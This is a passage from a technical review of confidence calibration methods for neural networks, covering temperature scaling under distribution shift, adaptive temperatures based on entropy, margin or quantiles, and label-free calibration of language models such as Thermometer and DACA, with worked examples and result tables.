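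These results show the consistency of the benefit more clearly than its size, because Roschewitz and colleagues plot the errors task by task and test the differences for significance but give no average reduction in ECE. They do report that softening the training labels and penalising low-entropy predictions halved the uncorrected ECE on Living17 and Entity30, compared with the standard loss. Across all tasks, networks trained this way and not recalibrated were statistically indistinguishable in calibration under shift from networks corrected with texture images.

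The texture images probably help by raising the temperature. In the example with 100 calibration inputs, adding ten texture images with the same three logits and equal labels raises T from 2.0 to 2.2. The same T still applies whether or not an image is shifted, so raising it lowers confidence on all images. This helps on shifted images if the model is overconfident there.

This would also explain why, on five of the eight tasks (chest X-rays, eye disease, tumours, Living17 and Entity30), better calibration under shift tended to come with a higher ECE on unshifted images, sometimes a much higher one. Adding texture images may therefore worsen calibration for a user who expects little shift.

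The result also reversed for ensembles, which average the predictions of several models, three in this case. Using the texture images often worsened calibration on shifted data, and more so on unshifted data, probably because averaging already lowers confidence where the models disagree and lowering it further makes the ensemble underconfident. Applying ordinary temperature scaling to each model before averaging worked best on shifted data, while scaling after averaging gave better results on unshifted data.

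Roschewitz and colleagues also tested a method that adjusts the temperature according to how far an input lies from the training examples in the network's internal representation. It helped substantially on mammograms, had little effect on several tasks, and made some corrections worse on tumour images. The choice of model had a more consistent effect. Networks fine-tuned from foundation models were better calibrated under shift than those trained from scratch, whichever correction was used. A comparison between networks of the same size indicated that pretraining explained the difference. Recalibrating with texture images still improved the calibration of the fine-tuned networks.

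### When the correction makes calibration worse

Lowering confidence is the right correction only for an overconfident model. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that the recent networks ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT were underconfident on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. ConvNeXt was right 86% of the time but had an ECE of 0.094. Temperature scaling reduced this to 0.016 by raising the model's confidence, which requires a temperature below 1.

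They then applied 19 kinds of corruption to the images, such as fog and blur, at five levels of severity. Accuracy fell faster than confidence. For the recent networks, this cancelled part of the original underconfidence, so their uncorrected ECE fell as the corruption got worse. Temperature scaling still raised their confidence, and at severity levels 4 and 5 it left EVA's ECE 0.018 and 0.034 higher than with no correction. More flexible methods, including isotonic regression, also left EVA worse calibrated than no correction at these levels.

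A two-class example shows how this happens. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.77 on every clean image and an accuracy of 0.86. The fitted temperature is 0.67, which raises the confidence to 0.86. On corrupted images, suppose the confidence and accuracy are both 0.60, so the model needs no correction. The same temperature raises the confidence to 0.65, creating a calibration error of 0.05.

The pattern also appeared on photographs that had not been artificially corrupted. ImageNet-V2 is a newer set of photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet. The recent networks' uncorrected ECE was 0.022 to 0.037 lower on ImageNet-V2 than on ImageNet, while the older networks' was 0.016 to 0.051 higher. Recalibration improved ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNet-V2 but worsened EVA's. It also worsened ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNet-A, which consists of photographs chosen because an older network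 misclassified them. Two of the three older networks still benefited from recalibration on both sets, though less on ImageNet-A.

A fitted temperature below 1 is therefore a warning sign when a shift is expected, because it will raise confidence when accuracy is likely to fall. The age of the architecture is a less reliable sign. After Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ConvNeXt and BEiT on images of skin lesions, the ECE of both networks rose with their error rate on corrupted images, as it does for older networks.

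### Satellite images under cloud

Temperature scaling fitted on clean satellite and aerial images did almost nothing to correct confidence under heavy cloud. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on top of each of 16 image encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, for four classification datasets. They fitted the temperature on 400 clean images per dataset, then tested it on images with simulated cloud at five levels of severity.

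| Encoders | ECE, clean images | ECE, cloud level 3 | After temperature scaling, cloud level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight trained on satellite or aerial images | 0.034 | 0.400 | 0.403 |
| Seven trained on ordinary photographs | 0.038 | 0.241 | 0.251 |

The averages combine increases and reductions in ECE. At cloud level 3, temperature scaling increased the ECE of nine of these 15 encoders and reduced that of the other six. The largest increase was for Swin-Tiny, from about 0.09 to 0.16, and the largest reduction, for Prithvi, was only from about 0.59 to 0.52. Nearly all the models were overconfident under cloud, so an increase in ECE suggests a fitted temperature below 1, as with EVA.

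The correction was small because there was little to correct on clean images. Under cloud, average accuracy across all 16 encoders fell from 84% to 34%, but confidence fell much less. Lehmann and colleagues found a possible reason in the encoders' internal representations. In encoders trained on satellite images, the representations changed less under corruption than in encoders trained on ordinary photographs, and confidence was less closely related to the size of the change. If the representation hardly changes, neither do the logits, and dividing them by a constant can't make confidence fall along with accuracy. The evidence is a correlation across a small number of encoders, and one of them, Panopticon, had a stable representation but relatively few confident errors.

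Replacing the linear classifier with a Gaussian process, which gives a distribution over possible classifiers instead of a single one, roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud. But it tripled the ECE on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108. Roschewitz and colleagues found the same kind of trade-off with texture images.

Ranking predictions by confidence also became less useful. On clean images, discarding the least confident 10% of predictions raised the accuracy of the rest, but this gain shrank towards zero as the corruption got worse. A better temperature would have helped little, since temperature scaling barely changes which predictions rank lowest. The clouds were simulated, so the exact figures may not carry over to real clouds.

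## Temperatures that depend on the entropy of each prediction

A single temperature rescales every prediction in the same way, although a model may be well calibrated on its confident predictions and badly overconfident on its doubtful ones. Entropy-based Temperature Scaling sets the temperature for each prediction according to that prediction's entropy. In *Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Robust Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, Balanya, Maroñas and Ramos (2022) examined what expressive calibrators, such as neural networks, learn when calibration data are plentiful, and found a relation between a prediction's entropy and how overconfident it is. They built this relation into the method's simple formula, so the calibration data only have to determine the relation's strength.

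### From entropy to a temperature

One version of the formula combines entropy with the logits. Sharma, Hindberg and colleagues (2026), in *Using deep learning for predicting cleansing quality of colon capsule endoscopy images*, write it as

T = softplus(w₁ · z + w₂ log H̄)

Here z is the list of logits, w₁ holds one weight per class, and w₂ is a single weight. H̄ is the entropy divided by its largest possible value, log K for K classes, so it runs from 0 to 1. The softplus function, log(1 + eˣ), keeps the temperature positive. With a constant b in place of the logit term, the temperature depends on entropy alone:

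T = softplus(b + w log H̄)

This leaves two numbers to fit, however many classes there are. One can fit them like an ordinary temperature, by minimising the log loss on a calibration set. If w comes out as zero, the formula reduces to a single temperature. If w is positive, doubtful predictions get higher temperatures than confident ones. With w = 0.3 and b = 1.5, for example:

| Logits | Confidence | H̄ | Temperature | New confidence | With T = 1.63 for both |
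|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 1, 0 | 0.991 | 0.052 | 1.05 | 0.988 | 0.933 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.665 | 0.758 | 1.63 | 0.545 | 0.545 |

A single temperature high enough for the doubtful prediction would lower the confident one by almost six percentage points, while the entropy-based temperature barely changes it. This is desirable if the model's confident predictions are as accurate as their confidence implies, but the calibration data can establish that only for the source task. If predictions at 0.99 are wrong a third of the time on a new task, the formula still assigns them a confidence of about 0.99.

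According to Balanya and colleagues, neural-network calibrators gave the best results when data were plentiful but were prone to fail when data were limited, as they often are in medical diagnosis. The entropy-based method matched or beat its competitors and stayed reliable with little data. Its robustness to a small calibration set doesn't imply robustness to a calibration set from a different task.

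### What entropy adds to confidence

With two classes, as in a model that answers only "Yes" or "No", entropy adds no information beyond the confidence. If the larger probability is p, the other is 1 − p, so p determines the entropy. The method can still map old confidence to new confidence in ways a single temperature can't, but a formula based directly on confidence could do the same.

With more than two classes, predictions with the same confidence can differ in entropy. For example, H̄ is 0.42 for a two-way prediction with probabilities (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0, 0) and 0.76 for a spread-out one with (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), so the spread-out prediction is more uncertain by entropy. But the two-way prediction is the harder case by margin, which is the gap between the two largest logits. Its margin is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, compared with log(0.6/0.1) = 1.79 for the spread-out one, so a small change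 in the input could reverse it.

The better signal for setting the temperature depends on how often each kind of prediction is right. Suppose both kinds are right 55% of the time. The two-way prediction then needs a temperature of 2.02 and the spread-out one only 1.13. A temperature above 1 moves probabilities towards equality, and an equal share is smaller when there are more options, so the same temperature lowers the spread-out prediction's confidence more. A temperature that rises with entropy would wrongly be higher for the spread-out prediction. Now suppose the two-way predictions are right 57% of the time and the spread-out ones 43%. The required temperatures are about 1.5 and 1.6, which the formula above happens to produce with the same w and b. But a single temperature of 1.5 gives confidences of 0.57 and 0.45, so ordinary temperature scaling may provide most of the correction even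 when the temperature should rise with entropy.

Guo, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling*, argue for the margin. Their method, SMART, feeds it into a small network that outputs the temperature. They prove that the margin m limits which temperatures can produce a desired confidence c above one half:

m / log((K − 1)c / (1 − c)) ≤ T ≤ m / log(c / (1 − c))

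With two classes the limits coincide, so the margin determines the temperature exactly. The largest logit alone sets no limit on the temperature. With five classes and a desired confidence of 0.55, the limits are 0.26 and 2.02 for the two-way prediction, and 1.13 and 8.93 for the spread-out one. The temperatures for the two examples are at opposite ends of their ranges because the two-way prediction has one serious competing class and the spread-out one has four equal ones.

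The proof gives only limited support for using the margin. The range is proportional to m, so it widens as the margin grows, although the paper states that it narrows. The proof also assumes the desired confidence is known, but the hard part of calibration is finding out how accurate such predictions are. Finally, it compares the margin with the largest logit, not with entropy.

Guo, Tao and colleagues compared entropy with other signals for training their temperature network, using five ImageNet classifiers. The average ECE was 0.045 before correction and 0.029 with a single temperature.

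| Signal given to the network | Average ECE |
|---|---|
| Margin | 0.005 |
| Largest logit | 0.008 |
| Entropy | 0.008 |
| All 1,000 logits | 0.009 |
| Confidence | 0.009 |

The margin did best on all five classifiers, but every signal removed at least three quarters of the original error. Entropy beat plain confidence on four of the five, but only by about 0.001 on average, even with 1,000 classes. The tests used ordinary ImageNet photographs, so they don't show which signal would work best on new data. Guo, Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the margin may be too coarse when doubt is spread over many classes, and entropy measures that spread.

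### Temperatures from larger networks

Parameterized Temperature Scaling (PTS) trains a small network to learn which features of the logits should determine the temperature. Tomani, Cremers and Buettner (2021), in *Parameterized Temperature Scaling for Boosting the Expressive Power in Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration*, sort the logits and pass the ten largest through two layers of five units each to compute a temperature. They fit the network's 91 weights by minimising the squared error between the probabilities and the labels. Because the ten logits include the top two, the network can compute the margin, and it can approximate the entropy when the remaining classes have little probability.

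On CIFAR-100, PTS reduced one network's ECE from 0.130 to 0.008, compared with 0.036 for a single temperature. On ImageNet the advantage was often smaller, for example 0.013 against 0.019 for ResNet-50. The calibration sets contained 5,000 images for CIFAR-100 and 12,500 for ImageNet. Tomani and colleagues report that PTS needs about as much data as simpler methods, which is hard to reconcile with the failures Balanya and colleagues found in complex calibrators. Results from Guo, Tao and colleagues support Balanya's group. When they varied the size of the calibration set for an ImageNet classifier, PTS was unstable at intermediate sizes.

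*Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (Joy, Pinto and colleagues, 2022) introduces AdaTS, which sets each input's temperature using the features that the classifier computes before its final layer. AdaTS trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then reconstructs it, on these features so that images of each class cluster around a separate centre. Inputs that the classifier gets wrong tend to land far from the centre. For each new input, AdaTS calculates how probable its position is under every class's cluster, and a small network turns these values into a temperature. An image with unusual features can therefore get a high temperature even when its logits are ordinary. Entropy and margin can't detect such images because they are computed only from the logits.

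Joy and colleagues also explain why the log loss trains any such network to predict errors. The loss is lowest at a temperature near zero when a prediction is correct, which pushes the confidence towards 1, and usually at a high temperature when the prediction is wrong. The network isn't given the label, so it has to learn which predictions are likely to be wrong. This makes it an error detector that outputs a temperature, and it can pick up features that go with errors only in the source task. It must also learn from images that the classifier didn't train on, because a classifier often gets nearly all its training images right, and a network trained on those would learn to be confident everywhere.

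### The case against the log loss

Guo, Tao and colleagues argue that minimising the log loss can make calibration worse. For example, suppose a two-class model makes half its predictions with a margin of 1 (confidence 0.73) and half with a margin of 4 (confidence 0.98). The less confident half is right 73% of the time and needs no correction, but the other half is right only 90% of the time.

| Temperature | Confidences | Log loss | ECE |
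|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 and 0.98 | 0.500 | 0.041 |
| 1.63 (lowest log loss) | 0.65 and 0.92 | 0.463 | 0.052 |

The log loss falls and the ECE rises. A change in temperature affects the log loss through each gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the margin, so a gap at margin 4 counts four times as much as one at margin 1. The best temperature for the log loss therefore improves calibration on the poorly calibrated half but worsens it on the half that was already well calibrated.

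Separate temperatures of 1 and 1.82 would correct both halves and end the conflict. In practice, the conflict remained even when the temperature could vary with the margin. Guo, Tao and colleagues trained SMART's network with the log loss on an ImageNet classifier for 80 passes through the data. The log loss kept falling, but the ECE began to rise after the 30th pass. By the end, the log loss was 15% lower than at that point and the ECE was 8% higher. Predictions with the same margin can still differ in how overconfident they are, but the network gives them all the same temperature.

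SMART instead minimises a smoothed version of the ECE. Each prediction counts partly towards several neighbouring bins, and a smooth function replaces the absolute value, so that small changes in temperature always change the objective gradually. The choice of objective turned out to matter as much as the choice of signal. These are ECEs for the ImageNet classifier ViT-B/16:

| Method | Fitted with the log loss | Fitted with the smoothed ECE |
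|---|---|---|
| Single temperature | 0.037 | 0.031 |
| PTS | 0.057 | 0.008 |
| SMART | 0.036 | 0.005 |

With the log loss, the margin was hardly better than a single temperature on this classifier. On ResNet-50, the margin with the log loss gave an ECE of 0.009, compared with 0.020 for a single temperature, and the new objective lowered it further to 0.005.

The test favours SMART, because the objective uses 15 soft bins and the reported ECE uses 15 hard ones. A rise in ECE also doesn't necessarily mean that the probabilities have become less useful, since log loss is a proper scoring rule and ECE is not. Guo, Tao and colleagues accept this, and present SMART as a way to improve calibration, not probabilities in general. They also prove that a form of their objective, plus a correction term, is an upper bound on calibration error, but the bound is loose, so the case for the objective rests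 on the experiments. For predictions that all have a confidence of 0.8 and are right 80% of the time, the true error is zero and the bound is at least 0.32.

### Results on shifted images

A temperature that varies between predictions can respond to a shift in a way that a single number can't. Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*, provide the cleanest test. Their temperature is

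T = a(1 − q) + b

where q is the share of calibration predictions whose confidence is no higher than this one's. Both a and b are positive, so the least confident predictions get the highest temperatures. Chakraborty and colleagues fitted the two numbers on clean CIFAR-100 images with the log loss, then applied them unchanged to images with 15 kinds of corruption. The ECEs for a ViT-B/16 network were:

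| Images | No correction | Single temperature | Quantile-adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.108 | 0.094 | 0.023 |
| Corrupted, level 1 | 0.157 | 0.139 | 0.034 |
| Corrupted, level 3 | 0.226 | 0.199 | 0.054 |
| Corrupted, level 5 | 0.330 | 0.293 | 0.099 |

At level 5, energy-based scaling had an ECE of 0.156, even though it was the only method with access to images from the target domain. These results are averages over corruptions, and ECE varied widely between them. For the quantile-adaptive method, the ECE at level 5 ranged from 0.03 for changes in brightness to about 0.20 for reduced contrast and several kinds of noise.

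Chakraborty and colleagues argue that the method works because it depends on the order of the confidences, which a shift largely preserves even though it may change their size. This explanation doesn't fit the procedure, because the method computes q by comparing each new prediction with the clean calibration images, not with the other corrupted ones. The temperature is therefore a fixed function of confidence, so an output with a confidence of 0.7 gets the same q and the same temperature whether the corruption is severe or absent.

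A more likely explanation is that the method magnifies drops in confidence. For example, in a two-class model with a = 2 and b = 1, a clean image with a margin of 4 has a confidence of 0.98. If that is the 80th percentile among clean images, the temperature is 1.4 and the corrected confidence is 0.95. Blur then halves the margin, and the confidence falls to 0.88. If that is the 20th percentile among clean images, the temperature rises to 2.6 and the corrected confidence falls to 0.68. With a fixed temperature of 1.4, it would have fallen only to 0.81.

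An entropy-based temperature with a positive w would do the same, since blur that lowers confidence usually raises entropy. Neither method can help if the shift doesn't change the logits, as with the satellite-image encoders that stayed confident under cloud. The magnification also worsens calibration if confidence falls but accuracy doesn't.

The size of the advantage is less certain than its direction, because the single temperature did unusually badly even on clean images, removing only an eighth of the ECE. On the same dataset, the single temperature that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues fitted in 2017 removed most of a different network's ECE.

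Chakraborty and colleagues also tested whether a more flexible function of q would transfer better, by replacing the straight line with 2, 4 or 10 connected segments. It transferred slightly worse. The ECE barely changed on clean images, but at corruption level 5 it rose from 0.099 with the straight line to 0.101 with 2 segments, 0.103 with 4 and 0.106 with 10. These differences are small, but they are consistent with the idea that a more flexible function uses its extra flexibility to fit details of the source data.

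SMART and PTS have lower ECEs than a single temperature on shifted images, but probably not because they transfer better. Guo, Tao and colleagues tested the methods on heavily corrupted ImageNet photographs and on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the same classes. Averaged over five classifiers, the ECE on sketches was 0.196 without correction, 0.042 with a single temperature, 0.016 with PTS and 0.009 with SMART. For ResNet-50, the single temperature lowered the ECE from 0.037 to 0.022 on clean photographs and from 0.223 to 0.021 on sketches. A temperature mild enough for the clean photographs could not have lowered the ECE on sketches that much, so Guo, Tao and colleagues probably fitted it on shifted images. In that case, the results show how well the methods adapt to new data when labels are available.

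| Method | Input signal | Numbers to fit | Result under shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTS | Ten largest logits | 91 | ECE of 0.012 on corrupted ImageNet and 0.016 on sketches, probably after refitting |
| AdaTS | Position of the features relative to each class's cluster | An autoencoder and a small network | Lower ECE than a single temperature on CIFAR-10 images with motion blur |
| SMART | Margin | 49 | ECE of 0.009 on both corrupted ImageNet and sketches, probably after refitting |
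| Quantile-adaptive | Confidence, as a quantile of the calibration set | 2 | ECE of 0.099 on the most corrupted CIFAR-100 images, without refitting |

The ECEs come from different datasets and networks, so readers can't use the table to rank the methods. The tests also change only the images and keep the same classes, so none of them changes the task.

### Refitting on images from a new source

Sharma and colleagues refitted an entropy-based scaler when they moved it to a new source of images. Their classifier assigns one of four cleanliness grades to images of the bowel taken by a swallowed camera. They trained it on 500 images from a Danish trial and tested it on 396 images from a separate study, labelled by different clinicians. They fitted the combined formula with the log loss on 99 of the new images and tested it on the other 297.

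Accuracy rose from 61.6% to between 71% and 77%, depending on the size of the scaler. Temperature alone never changes the predicted class, so the procedure must have altered the classifier's outputs in some other way. Sharma and colleagues report no ECE, so the result provides little evidence about calibration. Part of the gain may come from the mix of grades in the new data, where "Excellent" images were more common. With the two smaller scalers, accuracy rose for "Good" and "Excellent" images and fell for "Poor" and "Fair" ones.

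Refitting also means that the study didn't test transfer, since it had no scaler fitted on the Danish images to carry over. Refitting avoids that question but requires a set of labelled images from each new source. Ninety-nine labelled images are few for this purpose. At an accuracy of 62%, they determine the accuracy itself only to within about 10 points either way. A formula with two numbers suits such a small set, but Sharma and colleagues used a network with 16, 32 or 64 hidden units, which gives up much of the simplicity that made the entropy-based method attractive when data are scarce.

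*How well do frozen foundation models transfer?* (2026), a study of diabetic eye disease, fitted temperatures for three classifiers on development images and applied them without refitting to images from another collection. The classifiers were already well calibrated on the development images, with ECEs between 0.015 and 0.024, and the fitted temperatures were close to 1, from 1.02 to 1.28. On the other collection, the same temperatures left all three overconfident by roughly 5 to 15 points at most confidence levels. An entropy-based scaler might have done no better, because when a model is well calibrated at every level of entropy, the fitted w should be close to zero, which reduces the formula to a single temperature near 1.

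## Predicting the temperature of a task that has no labels

Labels from many tasks can show how the right temperature changes between tasks, which a temperature fitted on one task cannot. In *Thermometer*, Shen, Das and colleagues (2024) trained a network on dozens of labelled tasks to predict the temperature that a language model needs on a new task. The network uses only the new task's prompts, so it needs no labels for that task.

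Garg and colleagues proved that unlabelled data can't determine a model's accuracy without further assumptions. Thermometer assumes that the relation between prompts and the right temperature is the same on the new task as on the training tasks. This assumption would fail if, for example, a country rewrote its tax law after the model's training ended. Questions about tax would look the same and get the same temperature, but the model would answer fewer of them correctly.

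### From prompts to a temperature

A language model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, its final-layer features, from which it computes the logits of the next token. LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, the 2023 model in most of Shen and colleagues' tests, has 4,096 of these features. Thermometer passes them through three small networks side by side, each of which outputs one number. A last layer combines the three numbers, and a softplus function makes the result positive. The temperature for the task is the average over its prompts:

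T = (1/N) Σ t(x)

Here t(x) is the network's output for prompt x, and N is the number of prompts. If four prompts give 1.8, 2.2, 2.4 and 2.6, Thermometer divides the logits by 2.25 on every question in the task.

The average follows from treating each prompt as independent evidence about the task's temperature. Each prompt contributes a bell curve centred at t(x) with a variance of 0.01. Multiplying N of these curves gives a bell curve centred at the average with a variance of 0.01/N. For the 1,533 professional law questions in MMLU, the standard deviation is only 0.003, so Shen and colleagues use the average as a single value. The curve is this narrow because the prompts are assumed to be independent, so the temperature may still be off by more than 0.003.

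Training looks for the network weights that maximise

Σ over tasks [log p(correct answers | T) + λ log p(T)]

The first term is the usual objective of temperature scaling, the log-likelihood of the labels, but the network has to produce T from the prompts alone. The second term is a prior on the temperature, a gamma distribution with shape 1.25 and scale 4:

log p(T) = 0.25 log T − T/4 + constant

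The prior peaks at T = 1, which means no correction. It falls steeply as T approaches zero and slowly as T increases. Shen and colleagues gave it a small weight, λ = 0.01. With λ = 1, the average ECE on MMLU was 0.101 instead of 0.078. With no prior, training became numerically unstable.

Every batch of training prompts comes from one task and shares one temperature, so the labels only show whether that temperature was too high or too low. Each task is in effect a single training example, and the network has about 6.3 million weights, so the number of tasks matters. Average ECE on MMLU fell sharply when the number of training tasks rose from five to ten, then more slowly up to 56.

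### Free-form answers

Thermometer works on one-token answers, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. For free-form answers, Shen and colleagues asked the model whether its own answer was correct, as Xie and colleagues later did, and rescaled the logits of "yes" and "no". For training labels, they counted an answer as correct if it shared at least one word with a reference answer. This is lenient, since a wrong answer can easily share a word with the right one. On the six test datasets, the model's judgements matched these labels 70% to 89% of the time.

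The conversion also limits what a temperature can correct. With two options, dividing the logits by a positive number moves the confidence towards 0.5 or away from it, but never across it. If a model replies "yes" with a confidence of 0.7 to answers that are right 40% of the time, no temperature can lower that confidence to 0.4.

### Tests on held-out tasks

For MMLU, Shen and colleagues trained Thermometer on 56 of the 57 subjects, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every subject. They did the same with 23 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench, a more varied benchmark that includes arithmetic, fact checking and recognising digits drawn with text characters. For free-form answers, they used MRQA, a collection of reading-comprehension datasets, training on six and testing on six others. The table gives average ECEs.

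| Model and benchmark | No correction | One temperature fitted on the other tasks | Thermometer | Temperature fitted on the task's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, MMLU | 0.260 | 0.119 | 0.078 | 0.062 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, BIG-bench | 0.233 | 0.087 | 0.090 | 0.044 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, MRQA | 0.127 | 0.071 | 0.065 | 0.029 |
| FLAN-T5-XL, MMLU | 0.181 | 0.093 | 0.080 | 0.063 |
| FLAN-T5-XL, BIG-bench | 0.192 | 0.121 | 0.078 | 0.043 |

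On MMLU, Thermometer lowered LLaMA's ECE on all 57 subjects, but most of the gain didn't require predicting a temperature for each task. One shared temperature achieved 71% of the reduction possible with each task's own labels, and Thermometer achieved 92%. The two methods are closer by Brier score, which fell from 0.191 to 0.166 with the shared temperature and to 0.162 with Thermometer.

Part of the remaining error is probably sampling noise, because many MMLU subjects have only 100 to 200 test questions. If a perfectly calibrated model with accuracy near 50% answered 150 questions, in five bins of 30, chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.07. Thermometer's ECE of 0.078 may therefore be close to the lowest this test can measure.

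MMLU is also an easy test of transfer. All its questions are exam questions with four options, and a held-out subject such as college chemistry is similar to high-school chemistry, which is among the training tasks. BIG-bench tasks differ in both content and number of options, and on them Thermometer did no better for LLaMA than the shared temperature. Its predictions still correlated with the best temperatures, with a few outliers. The benchmark can't fully explain this result, because with FLAN-T5-XL, an older and smaller model, Thermometer had a lower ECE than the shared temperature on 20 of the 23 tasks.

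### One temperature per task or per input

The same network can also give each prompt its own temperature instead of averaging the temperatures. Shen and colleagues found that averaging worked slightly but consistently better on MMLU. On images, by contrast, temperatures that varied between inputs did better than a single one. The image methods learned from the task on which they were used, whereas Thermometer has to learn the differences between prompts from other tasks, and averaging removes the differences that don't carry over.

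Averaging over a few prompts is enough to estimate the temperature. The ECE was 0.081 with one prompt, 0.074 with 16 and 0.078 with 128, and these differences are within the margin of error. A single prompt apparently contains most of the information the network uses, which suggests that the network mainly identifies the kind of task.

### Larger models and small numbers of labels

Because a temperature is a single number, one predicted with one model can be applied to another. Shen and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to predict a temperature for each MMLU subject, then applied it to the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions. This improved the larger models' calibration too, and the same approach worked within the FLAN-T5 family. Thermometer also transferred between the BIG-bench and MMLU benchmarks in both directions.

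A temperature taken from a smaller model is right for a larger one only if both are similarly overconfident, which may not hold when they differ greatly in size. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that uncorrected ECE on medical exam questions fell as newer models got larger. In that case, a small model's temperature would lower a large model's confidence too much.

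On average over the MMLU subjects, ordinary temperature scaling had a lower ECE than Thermometer once it had more than about thirty labelled examples from the new task. Fewer would probably be enough on tasks like those in BIG-bench, where Thermometer was further behind the temperature fitted on the task's own labels. Thermometer needs labelled data from dozens of other tasks, so it makes most sense for someone who expects many new tasks and can't label any of them.

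### Using the pre-trained model's confidence

Luo and colleagues use a second model instead of labels. Developers first pre-train a language model to predict text, then post-train it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Pre-trained models are often well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but post-training tends to make them overconfident. The pre-trained version's probabilities could therefore replace labels when fitting the post-trained version's temperature.

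The simplest approach is to choose the temperature that brings the two models' probabilities as close together as possible, averaged over unlabelled questions. With closeness measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the best temperature satisfies

average of Σ pₖzₖ = average of Σ qₖzₖ

where p is the pre-trained model's probabilities, z the post-trained model's logits, and q the post-trained model's probabilities after scaling. This is the condition for ordinary temperature scaling, with the expected logit under p in place of the logit of the correct class.

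The problem comes from questions on which the two models choose different answers. Suppose the post-trained model's logits are always 2, 1 and 0. Where the models agree, suppose the average of these logits, weighted by the pre-trained model's probabilities, is 1.32, which gives a temperature of 2 and a confidence of 0.51. Where they disagree, suppose the pre-trained model's probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so the weighted average is 0.7. If the models disagree on a fifth of the questions, the overall average is 1.20, the temperature rises to 3.3 and the confidence falls to 0.44. But the low probability the pre-trained model gives to an answer it didn't choose is a poor guide to whether that answer is right, because post-training usually improves accuracy, so the post-trained model is usually right more often where the two disagree.

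Luo and colleagues state that the best temperature for such a question is infinite whenever the pre-trained model gives the post-trained model's choice less than an equal share of the probability. This is true with two options but not always with more. For example, the best temperature is about 0.7 when the post-trained logits are 3, 2.9 and 0 and the pre-trained probabilities are 0.3, 0.7 and 0. In their experiment with one model on two MMLU subjects, however, the temperature kept rising when they fitted it only on questions where the models disagreed.

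Their method, Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA), drops these questions and fits the temperature on the rest. These are average ECEs:

| Post-trained model | Benchmark | No correction | DACA | Temperature scaling with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | MMLU | 0.164 | 0.084 | 0.087 |
| Gemma-3-12B | MMLU | 0.237 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| Llama-3-70B | MMLU | 0.129 | 0.078 | 0.084 |
| Llama-3-70B | MedMCQA (medical exams) | 0.198 | 0.035 | 0.036 |
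| Qwen2.5-72B | MedMCQA (medical exams) | 0.218 | 0.039 | 0.041 |

On MMLU, the labelled version had only about 27 questions per subject on average, which helps explain DACA's lead. Labels are noisier in a sample this small, because each one records a single outcome, while the pre-trained model gives a probability for every option. The MedMCQA results are stronger evidence for DACA, because it matched the labelled version even though that version could use 30% of the questions.

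*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) independently tested DACA on MMLU with three other models. DACA reduced their ECEs from 0.107 to 0.047, from 0.257 to 0.070, and from 0.247 to 0.056.

### Where the pre-trained model misleads

DACA requires the pre-trained model to be calibrated on the questions where the models agree, but calibration across the full set of questions doesn't ensure this. Suppose a pre-trained model answers 100 questions with a confidence of 0.6 and gets 60 right. A stronger model chooses the same answer on 54 of those 60 questions and on 16 of the other 40. The shared answers are right 77% of the time (54 of 70), but DACA aims for a confidence of 0.6. The fitted temperature also applies to the questions that DACA dropped, where it hasn't been checked.

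The bias may matter most when the two models differ greatly in ability. GPT-4o has no public pre-trained version, so Luo and colleagues calibrated it with small pre-trained models from other developers. GPT-4o's ECE on MedMCQA fell from 0.212 to between 0.070 and 0.080, and was lower when the small model was better calibrated. The remaining error was still about twice that of Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, which were calibrated with pre-trained models from their own families.

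DACA did much worse on free-form answers. Luo and colleagues tested it on TruthfulQA, using the same yes-or-no conversion as Shen and colleagues. The ECE fell from 0.310 to 0.052 for Qwen2.5-32B, but was still 0.254 for Qwen2.5-14B and 0.170 for Llama-3-70B. Even the best result is less useful than it looks from the ECE, because all six corrected models had worse Brier scores (0.252 to 0.331) than a constant confidence of 0.5 would have had (0.25).

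*BaseCal* extends the idea to free-form answers in another way. It measures confidence as the average probability that the pre-trained model assigns to the tokens of the post-trained model's answer. With Llama-3.1-8B, this lowered the ECE from 0.173 to 0.031 on TriviaQA, but only from 0.526 to 0.296 on SQuAD, where temperature scaling with labels reached 0.091.

The approach may fail for reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* reports a test with five Qwen3 models and their pre-trained versions. The pre-trained versions' probabilities for the full responses had AUROCs between 0.34 and 0.43, so wrong answers tended to get higher confidence than correct ones. This is probably because such responses look very different from the text a pre-trained model learned to predict. The pre-trained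 versions scored text written by the post-trained models, as in *BaseCal*, so the result casts doubt on DACA's premise for reasoning models but doesn't test DACA itself. In Luo and colleagues' test of Qwen3-8B, the model chose a letter without reasoning first.

### Using the model's agreement with itself

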